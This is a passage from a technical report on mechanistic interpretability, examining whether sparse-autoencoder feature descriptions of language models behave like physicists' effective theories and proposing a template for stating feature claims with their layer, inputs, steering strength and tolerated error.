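Part of the objection is weak when applied to networks, because everything in a network is finite, including each activation, which is a finite sum. Another commenter observed that no interpretability calculation had yet failed to converge, although many were excessively complicated.

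The other part is more serious. Greenspan and colleagues describe renormalization as coarse-graining, which discards detail, followed by rescaling, which adjusts what is left so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale measurements. Interpretability researchers can coarse-grain by training a smaller SAE, but Greenspan and colleagues say that the principles for rescaling a network are "currently unknown". So there is no known rule for adjusting the results from a dictionary of 4,000 directions to agree with those from 64,000. A physicist can prove that some long-distance predictions don't depend on the spacing of a lattice, whereas an interpretability researcher has to train several SAEs and check whether the French direction turns up in each.

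### What an SAE leaves out

Rivat's second and third ingredients concern the terms that a theory omits. An SAE almost never reproduces an activation exactly, so

$$h = \sum_i z_i \phi_i + e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. This looks like the counterpart of the corrections that Newton's equation omits, which are small, ordered and predictable far from a star. For the analogy to hold, the reconstruction error would need to have the same properties.

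Researchers often report the share of the variance that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces, but this share doesn't show whether the remaining error is safe to ignore. Suppose twenty features are active, each with strength 1, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of the activation is then about 20. An SAE that misses one feature completely leaves a squared error of 1, or about 5%. An SAE that finds all twenty but makes each of them 22% too weak leaves about the same error. The second SAE would be good enough for most purposes, but the first might have missed the feature that determines whether the model refuses a request.

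A small average error doesn't imply a small effect on behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues similarly object that current tools, which optimise for accurate reconstruction or human interpretability, can't guarantee anything about what they miss. They borrow the physicists' term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks as the description gets coarser but still has a definite effect on large-scale behaviour.

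Principal component analysis comes closest to giving an ordered description. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Adding a tenth direction leaves the first nine unchanged and reduces the error by an amount the analyst can calculate. But Greenspan and colleagues report that these directions rarely have a single clear meaning. The method also ranks directions by variance, which needn't match their effect on the output.

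SAE directions are easier to interpret, but researchers normally train a larger dictionary from scratch instead of adding terms to a smaller one, and the smaller dictionary's directions may split or disappear. Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different directions if their training data or settings differ. There is therefore no agreed way to order the directions as first term, second term and so on.

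**Is the error predictable?** A reply in the comments on *Renormalization Redux* suggests that researchers should model the difference between a network and its interpretation, not just measure its size. The simplest model treats this error as nearly Gaussian, with no structure beyond correlations. If this were right, a researcher could estimate the error's covariance matrix $C$. When a later layer reads the activation along some direction $u$, the error would shift the reading by about $\sqrt{u^{\top} C u}$. If this came to 0.05, a shift of 0.5 would be ten standard deviations away and would practically never happen.

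This model would fail for rare features. Suppose the SAE misses a feature that is present at strength 1 in one token out of 10,000. The feature adds only 0.0001 to the variance, or a standard deviation of 0.01. A shift of 1 would then be a hundred standard deviations away, so the Gaussian model would give it almost no probability, although it happens once every 10,000 tokens. $C$ also depends on the texts on which the researcher measured it. If the missing feature is common in text messages, a covariance matrix measured on newspaper prose will be badly wrong for them, and nothing in the SAE will show the error.

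### Separation of scales

Rivat's fourth ingredient is stability. Greenspan and colleagues would like to establish something similar, which they call separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. For a given coarse description, they want to prove that no change confined to the discarded directions can alter a chosen output by more than some amount $\epsilon$. For French, the output might be the probability that the next word is French, and $\epsilon$ might be one percentage point. With such a proof, the feature description would be safe to use for predicting that output to within $\epsilon$, whatever the SAE had left out.

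They propose to check this by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring the change in the output. Random disturbances make this a weaker test, because in 1,024 dimensions a random disturbance of length 1 typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03, along any particular direction. If the output is sensitive to just one of the discarded directions, a disturbance of the same length along that direction could have about 32 times the effect, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

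Nobody has such a guarantee for features in a large language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove separation of scales first for toy models and under restricted conditions. They add that if discarding detail changes the output, the researcher may have chosen the wrong quantity as the scale, put the cutoff at the wrong level, used a measure of relevance that doesn't suit the computation, or discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature.

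They say they aren't claiming that networks are renormalizable in field theorists' strict sense. They claim that renormalization suggests good questions for interpretability, and they expect a rich analogy more than an exact correspondence. An effective realist can cite their paper as a research programme, but not as evidence that the physicists' argument already works for features.

### Too many features at once

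Superposition provides the best candidate for an intrinsic limit on features. The calculation in this subsection is original to this report, though it uses only standard facts about random vectors.

Suppose a network assigns each of 100,000 features a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, and $k$ of the features are active at some token, each with strength 1. An inactive feature's reading should be zero, but contributions from the active features give it a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$, as in the earlier estimate for fifty features in 4,096 dimensions. When $d$ is large, these readings are approximately normal. If we count a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, some inactive features will be counted by chance. The table gives the expected number for $d = 1{,}024$.

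| Active features ($k$) | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold in standard deviations | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 5.7 | 0.0008 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 230 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2,300 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 7,900 |

With 16 active features, a researcher would find all 16 and about 3 that aren't there. With 64, they would find about 63 of them and some 2,300 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the detections would be correct. The expected number of false detections passes one at about $k = 14$ active features. This limit is proportional to $d$, so it would be about 56 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. It depends little on the total number of features, and would fall only from 14 to 11 with a million of them.

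This limit is a lot like the radius $r_0$ in the effective theory of gravity. We can estimate it before testing the description on crowded activations, and the readings quickly get worse once we pass it. However, the description has no series of further terms with unknown coefficients. The obvious correction is to subtract the overlaps between directions, which we can calculate without new measurements.

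The numbers depend on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the directions are random. Training could give nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, and overlapping directions to features that rarely do. French and German seldom appear in the same sentence, so their directions could overlap without causing many mistakes. A network that did this could have many more active features before the readings failed. But real networks could also do worse. A feature with strength 5 contributes 25 times as much variance as a feature with strength 1, so a few strong features could make the weak ones unreadable. Related features may also have similar directions, so that French recipes would set off the detector for French law.

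The calculation also assumes that we read each feature separately. A nonlinear decoder could instead look for the smallest set of features that jointly explains the activation. This is the approach of compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics that researchers borrowed when they first studied superposition. For random directions and no other noise, a standard estimate is that such a decoder needs about $2k \ln(N/k)$ dimensions to recover $k$ active features out of $N$. For 64 features out of 100,000, this is about 940, just under 1,024. So an activation that produces 2,300 false detections when we read features separately may still determine all 64 features exactly.

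It's unclear how much this helps. The next layer also has to use the activation, and it mostly multiplies by weights and applies simple nonlinear functions, so it has little capacity for an elaborate search. A feature that only a clever decoder can recover may have no effect on what the network does next, in which case it isn't a feature in the sense used here. So the simple readout is probably closer to what matters, although a network could spread the decoding over several layers.

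Even if every assumption held, this limit would concern only how crowded an activation is, whatever kind of text produced it. A French contract full of names, dates and sums of money might exceed the limit while a sixteenth-century sonnet stayed well below it. The French direction could still fail on the sonnet for some other reason, and the calculation would not predict that failure.

### The effective theory of wide networks

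*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, develops an effective theory of neural networks with an explicit expansion parameter. It begins with a network whose weights are still random. The input to each neuron is a sum of many random contributions from the previous layer, so its distribution gets closer to normal as the layers get wider. In an infinitely wide network, the distribution is exactly normal and the neurons no longer interact.

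In a finite network, each layer adds a small departure from this ideal, inversely proportional to its width. These departures accumulate, so their total size depends on depth divided by width. For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, this ratio is 0.01, so the first correction is around 1% and the second is around 0.01%. For 500 layers of 500 neurons, the ratio is 1, and all the corrections matter. Anyone can calculate the ratio from the network's design before running it, so this is an intrinsic limit in roughly Rivat's sense.

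However, the theory describes the statistics of networks that start from random weights, and how training changes those statistics. It doesn't describe the directions an SAE finds in a particular trained model. Two networks with the same depth and width have the same expansion parameter even if one has learned French and the other chess.

The theory is also simplest where features matter least. *Renormalization Redux* explains that the weights of an infinitely wide network stay so close to their starting values that it cannot learn new features. Corrections for finite width relax this restriction, but a reply in the comments says that neither of the post's authors thinks of AI systems as being in this regime. A purely Gaussian model can capture only correlations in the data, and the reply calls it "a big accident" that such models can learn MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits.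 The hope, according to the reply, is that nearly Gaussian theories will describe what remains after some other interpretation has captured the structured part of the behaviour.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, predict a "mechanics" of learning that covers the training process and coarse statistics of the trained network. They compare this mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. If they are right, this division of labour may be permanent, and features, like most things in biology, may have no expansion parameter.

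### The weights are not hidden

A cutoff in fundamental physics usually marks the limit of current knowledge. For example, no one knows what happens to the electromagnetic field at $10^{-35}$ metres. A neural network has no comparable unknown level, because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

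Unlike in physics, a researcher with access to the model can compute exactly what the description leaves out. An SAE's error $e$ on an input is the activation minus the reconstruction. The researcher can remove $e$, run the rest of the network, and see which outputs change. The effective realist's "new physics" claim therefore has no close counterpart here. When a description of features fails, it fails because of details that somebody chose to ignore, not because of some unknown kind of entity.

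This need not make effective descriptions of networks unnecessary, or mean that only the weights are real. Physicists don't draw such conclusions about their own effective theories. Rivat points out that they often build these theories from the top down. For example, they can start with general relativity, assume weak gravity and low speeds, and derive Newton's equation together with its corrections. Weingarten (2026), in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding*, goes further, arguing that an effective theory can give a better understanding of a phenomenon than a more complete theory does. One of her examples is Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, the radioactive process in which a neutron becomes a proton. Fermi's theory treats the particles as interacting at a single point, whereas the more complete theory includes the W boson, a particle that carries the interaction.

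Access to the weights even helps the realist in one way. Baron and colleagues hold that universal laws, together with the conditions that define a domain, make an effective law true in that domain. For a network, the weights play the part of the universal laws. The weights, the layer and the distribution of inputs together determine whether activations along $v$ track French, even if nobody finds that description convenient.

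Nobody can yet derive from a language model's weights how fast an SAE's errors grow as the text becomes less like newspaper prose. Physicists can do the equivalent for Newton's theory, using general relativity to show how fast its errors grow as speeds increase. Computing the SAE's error one input at a time doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token texts.

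Interpretability researchers know the laws of their system exactly, while physicists don't know which laws hold at shorter distances. But physicists know what it means to go to shorter distances, and interpretability researchers have no agreed way to order inputs by how far they are from the ones already tested. They also don't know which inputs the network will receive.

### Which limits are intrinsic

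This access might produce an intrinsic limit for steering. If the network consists of smooth functions, the effect of adding $\alpha v$ to an activation is a power series in $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small, and a researcher can calculate its coefficients from the weights. Suppose the log-odds of a French continuation change by $2\alpha - 0.1\alpha^2$ plus smaller terms. At $\alpha = 2$ the second term is a tenth of the first, and at $\alpha = 20$ they are equal, so the linear prediction is unreliable near 20. This example has all of Rivat's ingredients, at least roughly. But the coefficients differ between inputs, so a strength that is safe for one sentence may be too large for another.

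The table sorts the limits on a claim about an SAE feature.

| Limit | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features active at once | Intrinsic, if the superposition assumptions roughly hold | The noise grows as $\sqrt{k/d}$, which anyone can calculate in advance |
| Strength of steering | Intrinsic for a single input | The series in $\alpha$ shows where the linear prediction fails |
| Dictionary size | Neither, by itself | The analyst chooses it, and it limits the detail of the description without showing where predictions fail |
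| Layer | Extrinsic | Researchers have to test whether the direction means the same thing at another layer |
| Kind of input | Extrinsic | Nothing in the SAE indicates which texts it will describe badly |

A reliable gap in a network's spectrum or a proof of separation of scales could add another intrinsic limit. At present, though, the limit that matters most in practice is the kind of input, which is extrinsic. Researchers can make this limit easier to find, for example by checking whether the reconstruction error rises on new texts before they rely on a feature there. But they still have to run the network on those texts, and the error could be low even if an important feature is missing.

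By Rivat's standard, a description of a network in terms of features is mostly not an effective theory. It is more like Newton's original theory of gravity, whose limits are extrinsic. A realist can still believe such a theory within the range where people have tested it, but can't use the theory to find where that range ends.

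## How to write a feature claim with its regime

A description of features seldom indicates where it will fail, so anyone who makes a claim about a feature has to write down its limits. "Layer twelve has a French feature" includes no limits. It could mean that a probe can detect French at that layer, that changing the activations there makes the model write in French, or that the model would have answered one particular question in English without the French direction. Each of these claims needs its own evidence and may hold for different inputs.

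### Four terms from causal inference

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. Four of the paper's terms help describe a regime.

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question. For a probe, it might be the share of newspaper sentences that the probe correctly sorts into French and English. For steering, it might be the average change in the probability of a French continuation. Estimating one of these quantities well gives the researcher little information about the other.

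An intervention class is the set of changes whose effects a claim covers. Removing the French direction from an activation and adding a large multiple of it are different interventions, and the model may respond to one but not the other.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that a researcher can't tell apart with the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Similarly, a researcher with a corpus of formal French and casual English can't tell whether a direction stands for French or for formality, and also needs some casual French or formal English. How finely the researcher must distinguish hypotheses depends on the purpose. Steering may only require a subspace that several related concepts share, whereas editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires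 isolating single elements.

Transportability concerns whether a causal relationship found in one setting also holds in another. Suppose adding the French direction works on newspaper prose. To argue that it will work on text messages, a researcher has to say how the two kinds of text differ and why the effect doesn't depend on those differences. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed formal methods for such arguments, but Joshi and colleagues say interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted them.

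### Three claims that need separate regimes

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself establish a claim on the next.

"French is decodable here" is a claim about association. The researcher only observes activations, so the regime must specify a set of inputs and a measure of accuracy, but no intervention. Such a claim can be true even if the network doesn't use the information. Joshi and colleagues cite work on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which a probe identified parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

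"Changing this changes the output" is a claim about intervention, so its regime must also specify the change, its strength and how the output is measured. The inputs will usually differ too. A researcher would test a French probe on French and English sentences, but would steer towards French from English prompts. A steered activation may also be unlike any the probe has classified. Joshi and colleagues point out that an observed effect may depend on details of the procedure, such as how the researcher injected the change or which text a replacement activation came from.

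"This would have changed that answer" is a counterfactual claim about a single case, and an average effect can't establish it. Suppose steering raises the number of French answers from 10 to 40 in a set of 100 prompts. Thirty answers may have switched from English to French while the rest kept their language, or 40 may have switched to French while the original 10 switched to English. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on the 10 answers that were already French. The regime of a counterfactual claim is therefore one prompt, together with everything the researcher holds fixed, including the random draws used to sample the answer.

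Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims about networks are mostly unverifiable at present. To establish one, a researcher would have to infer the background factors behind the observed run, change one variable, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. They say that ordinary activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, changes the variable but lacks the model of background factors that the other two steps need.

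This seems too pessimistic for some claims. Anyone with the weights can test the effect of editing one activation by rerunning the same prompt with the same random seed and checking whether the answer changes. But a rerun can't settle a claim about the concept, such as "if the model hadn't recognised the text as French, it would have answered in English". Removing one direction may leave other traces of French in the activations, and the researcher has to decide whether to remove those too. Joshi and colleagues themselves treat the conditions under which patching gives the right counterfactual answer as an open question.

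Researchers often use words that blur these differences. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the method supported, often because of a verb such as "encodes". The estimate is rough because language models did most of the annotating and it isn't always obvious which rung a verb implies.

### The nine entries

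A feature claim should come with the following entries. Several use Joshi and colleagues' terms. The range of activation strength and the tolerated error come from the idea of an effective theory.

1. *Network and version.* Further training can change what a direction does, so a result for one version may not apply to the next.
2. *Layer and token position.* A direction may have a different role at another layer, and a feature may be active on only some of the tokens in a word.
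3. *Inputs.* The author should describe these so that someone else could collect them without looking at the feature. "French newspaper articles from 2025" passes this test. "Texts on which the French direction works" does not, because the claim can't fail on them. The description should include how common the property is.
4. *Scale of description.* For an SAE, this means the size of the dictionary and its training settings. The author should also say whether the claim is about one direction or a subspace.
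5. *Range of activation strength.* Weak and strong readings along the same direction may have different causes.
6. *Type and strength of intervention.* If the author made no intervention, this entry should say "none", which tells the reader that the claim is only about association.
7. *Measured quantity.* This is the estimand. "The share of active tokens that are French" is precise enough to check, but "responds to French" is not.
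8. *Tolerated error.* This is how far the measured quantity may fall short before the author would withdraw the claim.
9. *Expected failures.* The author should name some inputs or interventions for which the claim will probably be false. This makes them say what they think the claim depends on, which is also what anyone would need to know before applying it elsewhere.

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that are reproducible and falsifiable. Another researcher can use the first seven entries to repeat the test and the last two to see which results would count against the claim.

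A claim that French is decodable might have the following entries. The model is version 1.0, and the activations come from layer 12 at the last token of each sentence. The inputs are equal numbers of French and English sentences from newspapers printed in 2025. Of the sentences whose reading along direction 512 of a 16,000-direction SAE exceeds 3, at least 95% are French. There is no intervention, and the author expects the claim to fail for Catalan and for sentences of fewer than four words.

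A steering claim about the same direction would keep the network, the layer and the dictionary but change most of the other entries. The inputs might be English sentences only, and the intervention might add 2 to 6 units of the direction at every token. The author might claim that this raises the share of French continuations by at least 50 percentage points, and expect ungrammatical output above 10 units.

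### The Arabic-script feature of 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the earliest detailed claims about an SAE feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a one-layer language model, trained SAEs on the activations of its 512 neurons, and examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. The model is tiny by current standards and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but they published enough detail to fill in most of the template.

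They chose the feature partly because it is easy to check. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks, so a program can recognise Arabic script without consulting the feature. For a stretch of text $s$, Bricken and colleagues calculated how much more probable $s$ would be in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule,

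$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

They set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character belonged to an Arabic block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. About 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013, the score is about 6.6 for a purely Arabic stretch and about −16.4 for any other, so a cutoff at zero easily separates them. For tokens that are only part of a character, they estimated the probability from a sample of the token's occurrences.

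The table fills in the template.

| Entry | What Bricken and colleagues report | What they leave unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Network and version | A one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens; a matching feature in a second model that differed only in its random seed | Whether the claim extends to models with more layers or other training data |
| Layer and token position | The only layer of neurons; usually just the last token of a character that takes up several tokens | Nothing important |
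| Inputs | The Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, with 0.13% of tokens in Arabic script | Results for other sources, or for Arabic, Persian and Urdu separately |
| Scale of description | One direction from a dictionary of 4,096 | The full set of directions that represent Arabic script |
| Activation strength | 25% of tokens are in Arabic script when the feature is barely active, and 98% when its activation exceeds 5 | A minimum strength for the claim |
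| Intervention | Setting the feature to zero throughout a text, or to its highest observed value | What other settings would do |
| Measured quantity | The share of active tokens in Arabic script (81%); a correlation of 0.74 with the Unicode score over 40 million tokens; changes in the probabilities of tokens | The average size of the effect on the output |
| Tolerated error | None | The lowest share or correlation that would still support the claim |
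| Expected failures | None in advance, though they describe gaps that they found | Kinds of text on which the feature should fail |

In a random sample of examples, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different direction in the same dictionary was active on exactly those instances. Another direction was active on the first token of split characters, where the main feature was also inactive. So the evidence supports the claim that this direction is one of several that represent Arabic script.

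The missing tolerance also matters. Bricken and colleagues call 0.74 a substantial correlation, but this number combines two kinds of error. If we simplify by treating the feature as either on or off, the correlation for a rare property is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of active tokens that are in Arabic script, and recall is the share of Arabic-script tokens on which the feature is active. A correlation of 0.74 could come from 81% precision and 68% recall, or from 55% precision and 100% recall. Someone who wants to find every Arabic passage would prefer the second, and someone who wants few false alarms would prefer the first. A tolerance for each kind of error would make it clear which use the claim supports.

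The two interventions have different regimes. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero in texts that contained Arabic script, the model predicted Arabic-script tokens less well, but its prediction of a full stop, which other scripts also use, improved. They also set the feature to its highest observed value on a different kind of input, the numbers from one to ten separated by commas, and report that the text the model then generated fitted their interpretation of the feature. The first intervention is evidence that the model uses the feature when it processes Arabic script, and the second shows that the feature can affect the output when the input contains no Arabic.

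The evidence for the claim is strong within this regime. The feature's effects on the output are especially good evidence, because the SAE was trained only on activations, not on what the model did with them. But Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features that were easy to analyse. They also suggest that a good description of a feature should make sense on diverse data, possibly including artificial or unusual examples designed to test it. The published percentages for this feature come from ordinary dataset text.

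### Why activation strength belongs in the regime

The claim "When this feature is active, the token is in Arabic script" is right 81% of the time overall, but it is usually false when the feature is weakly active and almost always true when it is strongly active.

One possible reason, which Bricken and colleagues mention, is that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one. Suppose the direction for Arabic script has an overlap of 0.2 with a direction for Hebrew. A Hebrew text with strength 5 along its own direction then produces a reading of 1 for Arabic, so a reading of 1 is ambiguous. The Hebrew text would need a strength of 30 to produce a reading of 6, which might never occur.

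Activation strength also affects how well a claim holds on different inputs. Suppose Arabic script is ten times rarer in a new corpus, at 0.013% of tokens, but the feature responds to each kind of token as before. The feature then produces about ten times as many false positives for each correct detection. The table shows the effect on the published percentages.

| Activation | Share in Arabic script, original data | Share in Arabic script, new corpus |
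|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | 3% |
| Any activity | 81% | 30% |
| Above 5 | 98% | 83% |

A claim based on any activation of the feature, however weak, goes from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though the network and the feature are unchanged. A claim restricted to activations above 5 becomes less accurate but remains useful. This is also why the description of the inputs should include how common the property is.

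Raising the minimum strength means the claim covers fewer tokens. In a one-layer model, this may not matter much for explaining the output, because a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost proportional to its activation, so weak activations have weak effects. Bricken and colleagues think that larger models probably behave similarly, but they say there is no conclusive argument for this. Later layers in a larger model could amplify a weak activation, so a researcher who excludes weak activations should check how much those activations affect the output.

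### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

A label without a regime can mislead even when the feature behaves consistently. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied public SAEs for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model had labelled the features. One feature at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but the researchers found that it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin".

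They then steered against the feature with a coefficient of −20. The prompt described a funeral at which five people "lowered the". The model continued with text about a coffin when it wasn't steered, but under steering it avoided that word and used others such as "casket". It could still write about burial, so the feature seems to concern a string of letters rather than a drink or a funeral. The claim "responds to the token 'coff' at layer 29" would have predicted both the activations and the effect of steering.

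An automatic labeller could easily miss this. Suppose "coff" begins the word "coffee" 99% of the time in some corpus. If the labeller reads twenty random examples in which the feature is active, the probability that none of them contains a coffin is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. In that case, both "coffee" and "the letters c-o-f-f" would fit all twenty examples. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a label depends on the texts used for comparison, so researchers should report the label together with those texts.

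The label "coffee" is sometimes right. At layer 18, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" that responds to both "coffee" and "espresso" and also works in German and Japanese. When they steered with this feature at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Its label is nearly the same as that of the feature that tracks the letters, so a reader can't tell from the labels which one tracks the drink.

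Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. Their examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

### Common faults

**The label is broader than the test set.** Besides the coffee feature, Ronge and colleagues found one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that also responded to exposure in photography. If the test set contains only hazards and formative experiences, the author should either limit the label to those uses or add other uses of "exposure" to the test set. The most useful additions are texts that separate the proposed label from its closest rivals. For the coffee feature, one such text is an espresso recipe that never mentions "coffee".

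**The author leaves out the steering strength.** "Steering with this feature produces lists" may be true at one strength and false at another. Ronge and colleagues used coefficients of 2 for coffee, 10 for sadness and 15 for phrases like "would have". A number alone isn't enough, because research groups define strength differently. Ronge and colleagues say that their coefficient $c$ changes a feature's value from $z$ to $z + cz$, so a coefficient of 5 multiplies the value by six and −1 sets it to zero. They also discuss an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers set a feature to five times its maximum activation. If the feature is inactive, the first method does nothing, but the second could transform the output.

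A large negative coefficient does far more than remove the feature. On the same definition, a coefficient of −20 changes $z$ to $-19z$. If the model then stops writing "coffin", this shows that a strong push against the direction prevents the word, but not that the model needs the feature to write it. To test that, a researcher would use −1, which sets $z$ to zero.

The range of safe steering strengths also depends on what is measured. Anthropic researchers steered with 29 features and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 had little effect on scores in a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect on anything would also leave these scores unchanged. A steering claim needs one measurement to show that the intended change occurs and another to show that the model still works.

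**The claim has no stated tolerance.** If the author doesn't say how much error the claim allows, a supporter can call 81% precision a success and a critic can call it a failure. The right tolerance depends on the use. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a feature is active, and this happens 10,000 times a day, 81% precision means 1,900 false alarms a day. With the same number of alarms, 98% precision would mean 200. But a monitor that ignores weak activations to reach 98% would also raise fewer alarms overall and might miss more real cases.

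**The researcher names the regime after seeing the results.** Suppose a researcher tests a useless feature on twenty kinds of text, and it has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher then announces that the feature works on, say, cookery blogs, the claim will have a precise regime and supporting data but will still be false. Narrowing a regime after a failure can be sensible, but the narrower claim is a new hypothesis, and the researcher has to test it on texts that weren't used to choose it.

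## Fixing the layer and the scale of description

A claim about a French direction at layer 12 of a network, in a dictionary of 16,000 directions, depends on the researcher's choice of layer and dictionary size. The direction may be part of how the network processes French, or it may exist only because of those choices, as mirror fermions exist only because of a lattice. To find out, the researcher can change the layer and dictionary size and check whether the direction is still there.

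### Why directions change with depth

Suppose French text shifts the activation at layer 12 by a vector $v$ of length one. Suppose each later layer adds another component to this shift, 0.3 long and perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After $n$ more layers the shift is $v + 0.3(w_1 + \dots + w_n)$. Its cosine similarity with $v$ (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length one) is

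$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.09\,n}}.$$

The similarity is 0.96 after one layer, 0.86 after four and 0.69 after twelve, but it is always above 0.95 between neighbouring layers. So a researcher who matched each layer to the next would follow one French feature from layer 12 to layer 24, while a researcher who compared those two layers directly might conclude that they had different features.

In this example $v$ would still detect French at layer 24, because perpendicular additions don't change $v \cdot h$. But a layer can subtract $v$ and write French along another direction. A probe from layer 12 would then fail even though the network still represents French.

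Features can also respond to different things at different depths. An early layer might have features for accents and the word "est", while a later layer might have a feature for the language itself.

### Matching features across layers

An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder contains the directions $\phi_i$ that rebuild the activation. The simplest way to match features across layers is to compare decoder directions. This doesn't require running any text through the model, but it makes sense only if the layers share coordinates, as they do in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its update. Hidden neurons inside different layers don't share coordinates, so the seventh neuron in one layer has nothing to do with the seventh in another.

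Researchers can instead run both SAEs on the same text and match features that are active on the same tokens. This works even if the direction has rotated, but the result depends on the text. In a corpus of French contracts and casual English chat, a French feature at layer 12 could match a formality feature at layer 20.

A third method is to train one dictionary on several layers at once. Each feature has a single activation for each token but a separate vector for each layer, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer. Features don't have to be matched across layers, but the method assumes that a feature's strength rises and falls together at all its layers. If a network recognises French gradually, over several layers, the dictionary may misrepresent this as one persistent feature.

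A high match rate between neighbouring layers doesn't show how many layers a feature lasts. If 90% of features carry over at each step and every feature is equally likely to be lost, only 35% remain after ten steps. If the losses always fall on short-lived features, almost 90% could last all ten steps. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, may be closer to the second case. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that most features with a match in the next layer also reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random starting point.

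Balagansky and colleagues found evidence of persistence by matching features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they say the good matches probably depend on this.

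*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that decoder directions tend to stay near their initial values during training. Suppose the SAEs at two layers start with the same decoder vector, and training moves the two copies in unrelated directions until each has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original. Their similarity to each other is then about $0.85^2$, or 0.72. Many studies count anything above 0.7 as a match, so these two features would match only because they started from the same vector. The match rates from Gemma Scope are therefore a poor guide to how long features persist across layers.

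Using a different seed for each layer removes this problem, but many features fail to match across seeds even at a single layer. The researcher therefore needs the match rate between seeds at one layer as a baseline. If 60% of features match between two seeds at layer 12, and 45% match between layers 12 and 13 with different seeds, then roughly three quarters of the reproducible features carry over to layer 13.

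### When a claim can cover several layers

A claim about "layers 12 to 18" can mean that one direction works at all seven layers, or that each layer has its own French direction and some rule connects them. The author should say which is meant and, in the second case, state the rule. For a single direction, the minimum strength may need rescaling at each layer, because activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so a reading of 3 may be high at layer 12 but ordinary at layer 18.

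The claim should pass its own test at every layer in the band, not only on average. If the share of active tokens that are French is 98% at six layers and 70% at the seventh, the average is 94%, which hides the failure. Steering should also be tested separately at each layer. A vector added at layer 12 also passes through layers 13 to 18, so its effect on the output doesn't identify the layer where it was used. Adding the vector at all seven layers at once is a different intervention from adding it at one.

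The reliability of the SAEs also varies with depth, so a check at one layer can't replace a check at another. In Pythia 160M, a small open model, Paulo and Belrose found that the feature overlap between seeds was similar across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducibility generally improved with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but not in all the Pythia models they tried.

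### What dictionary size and sparsity change

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

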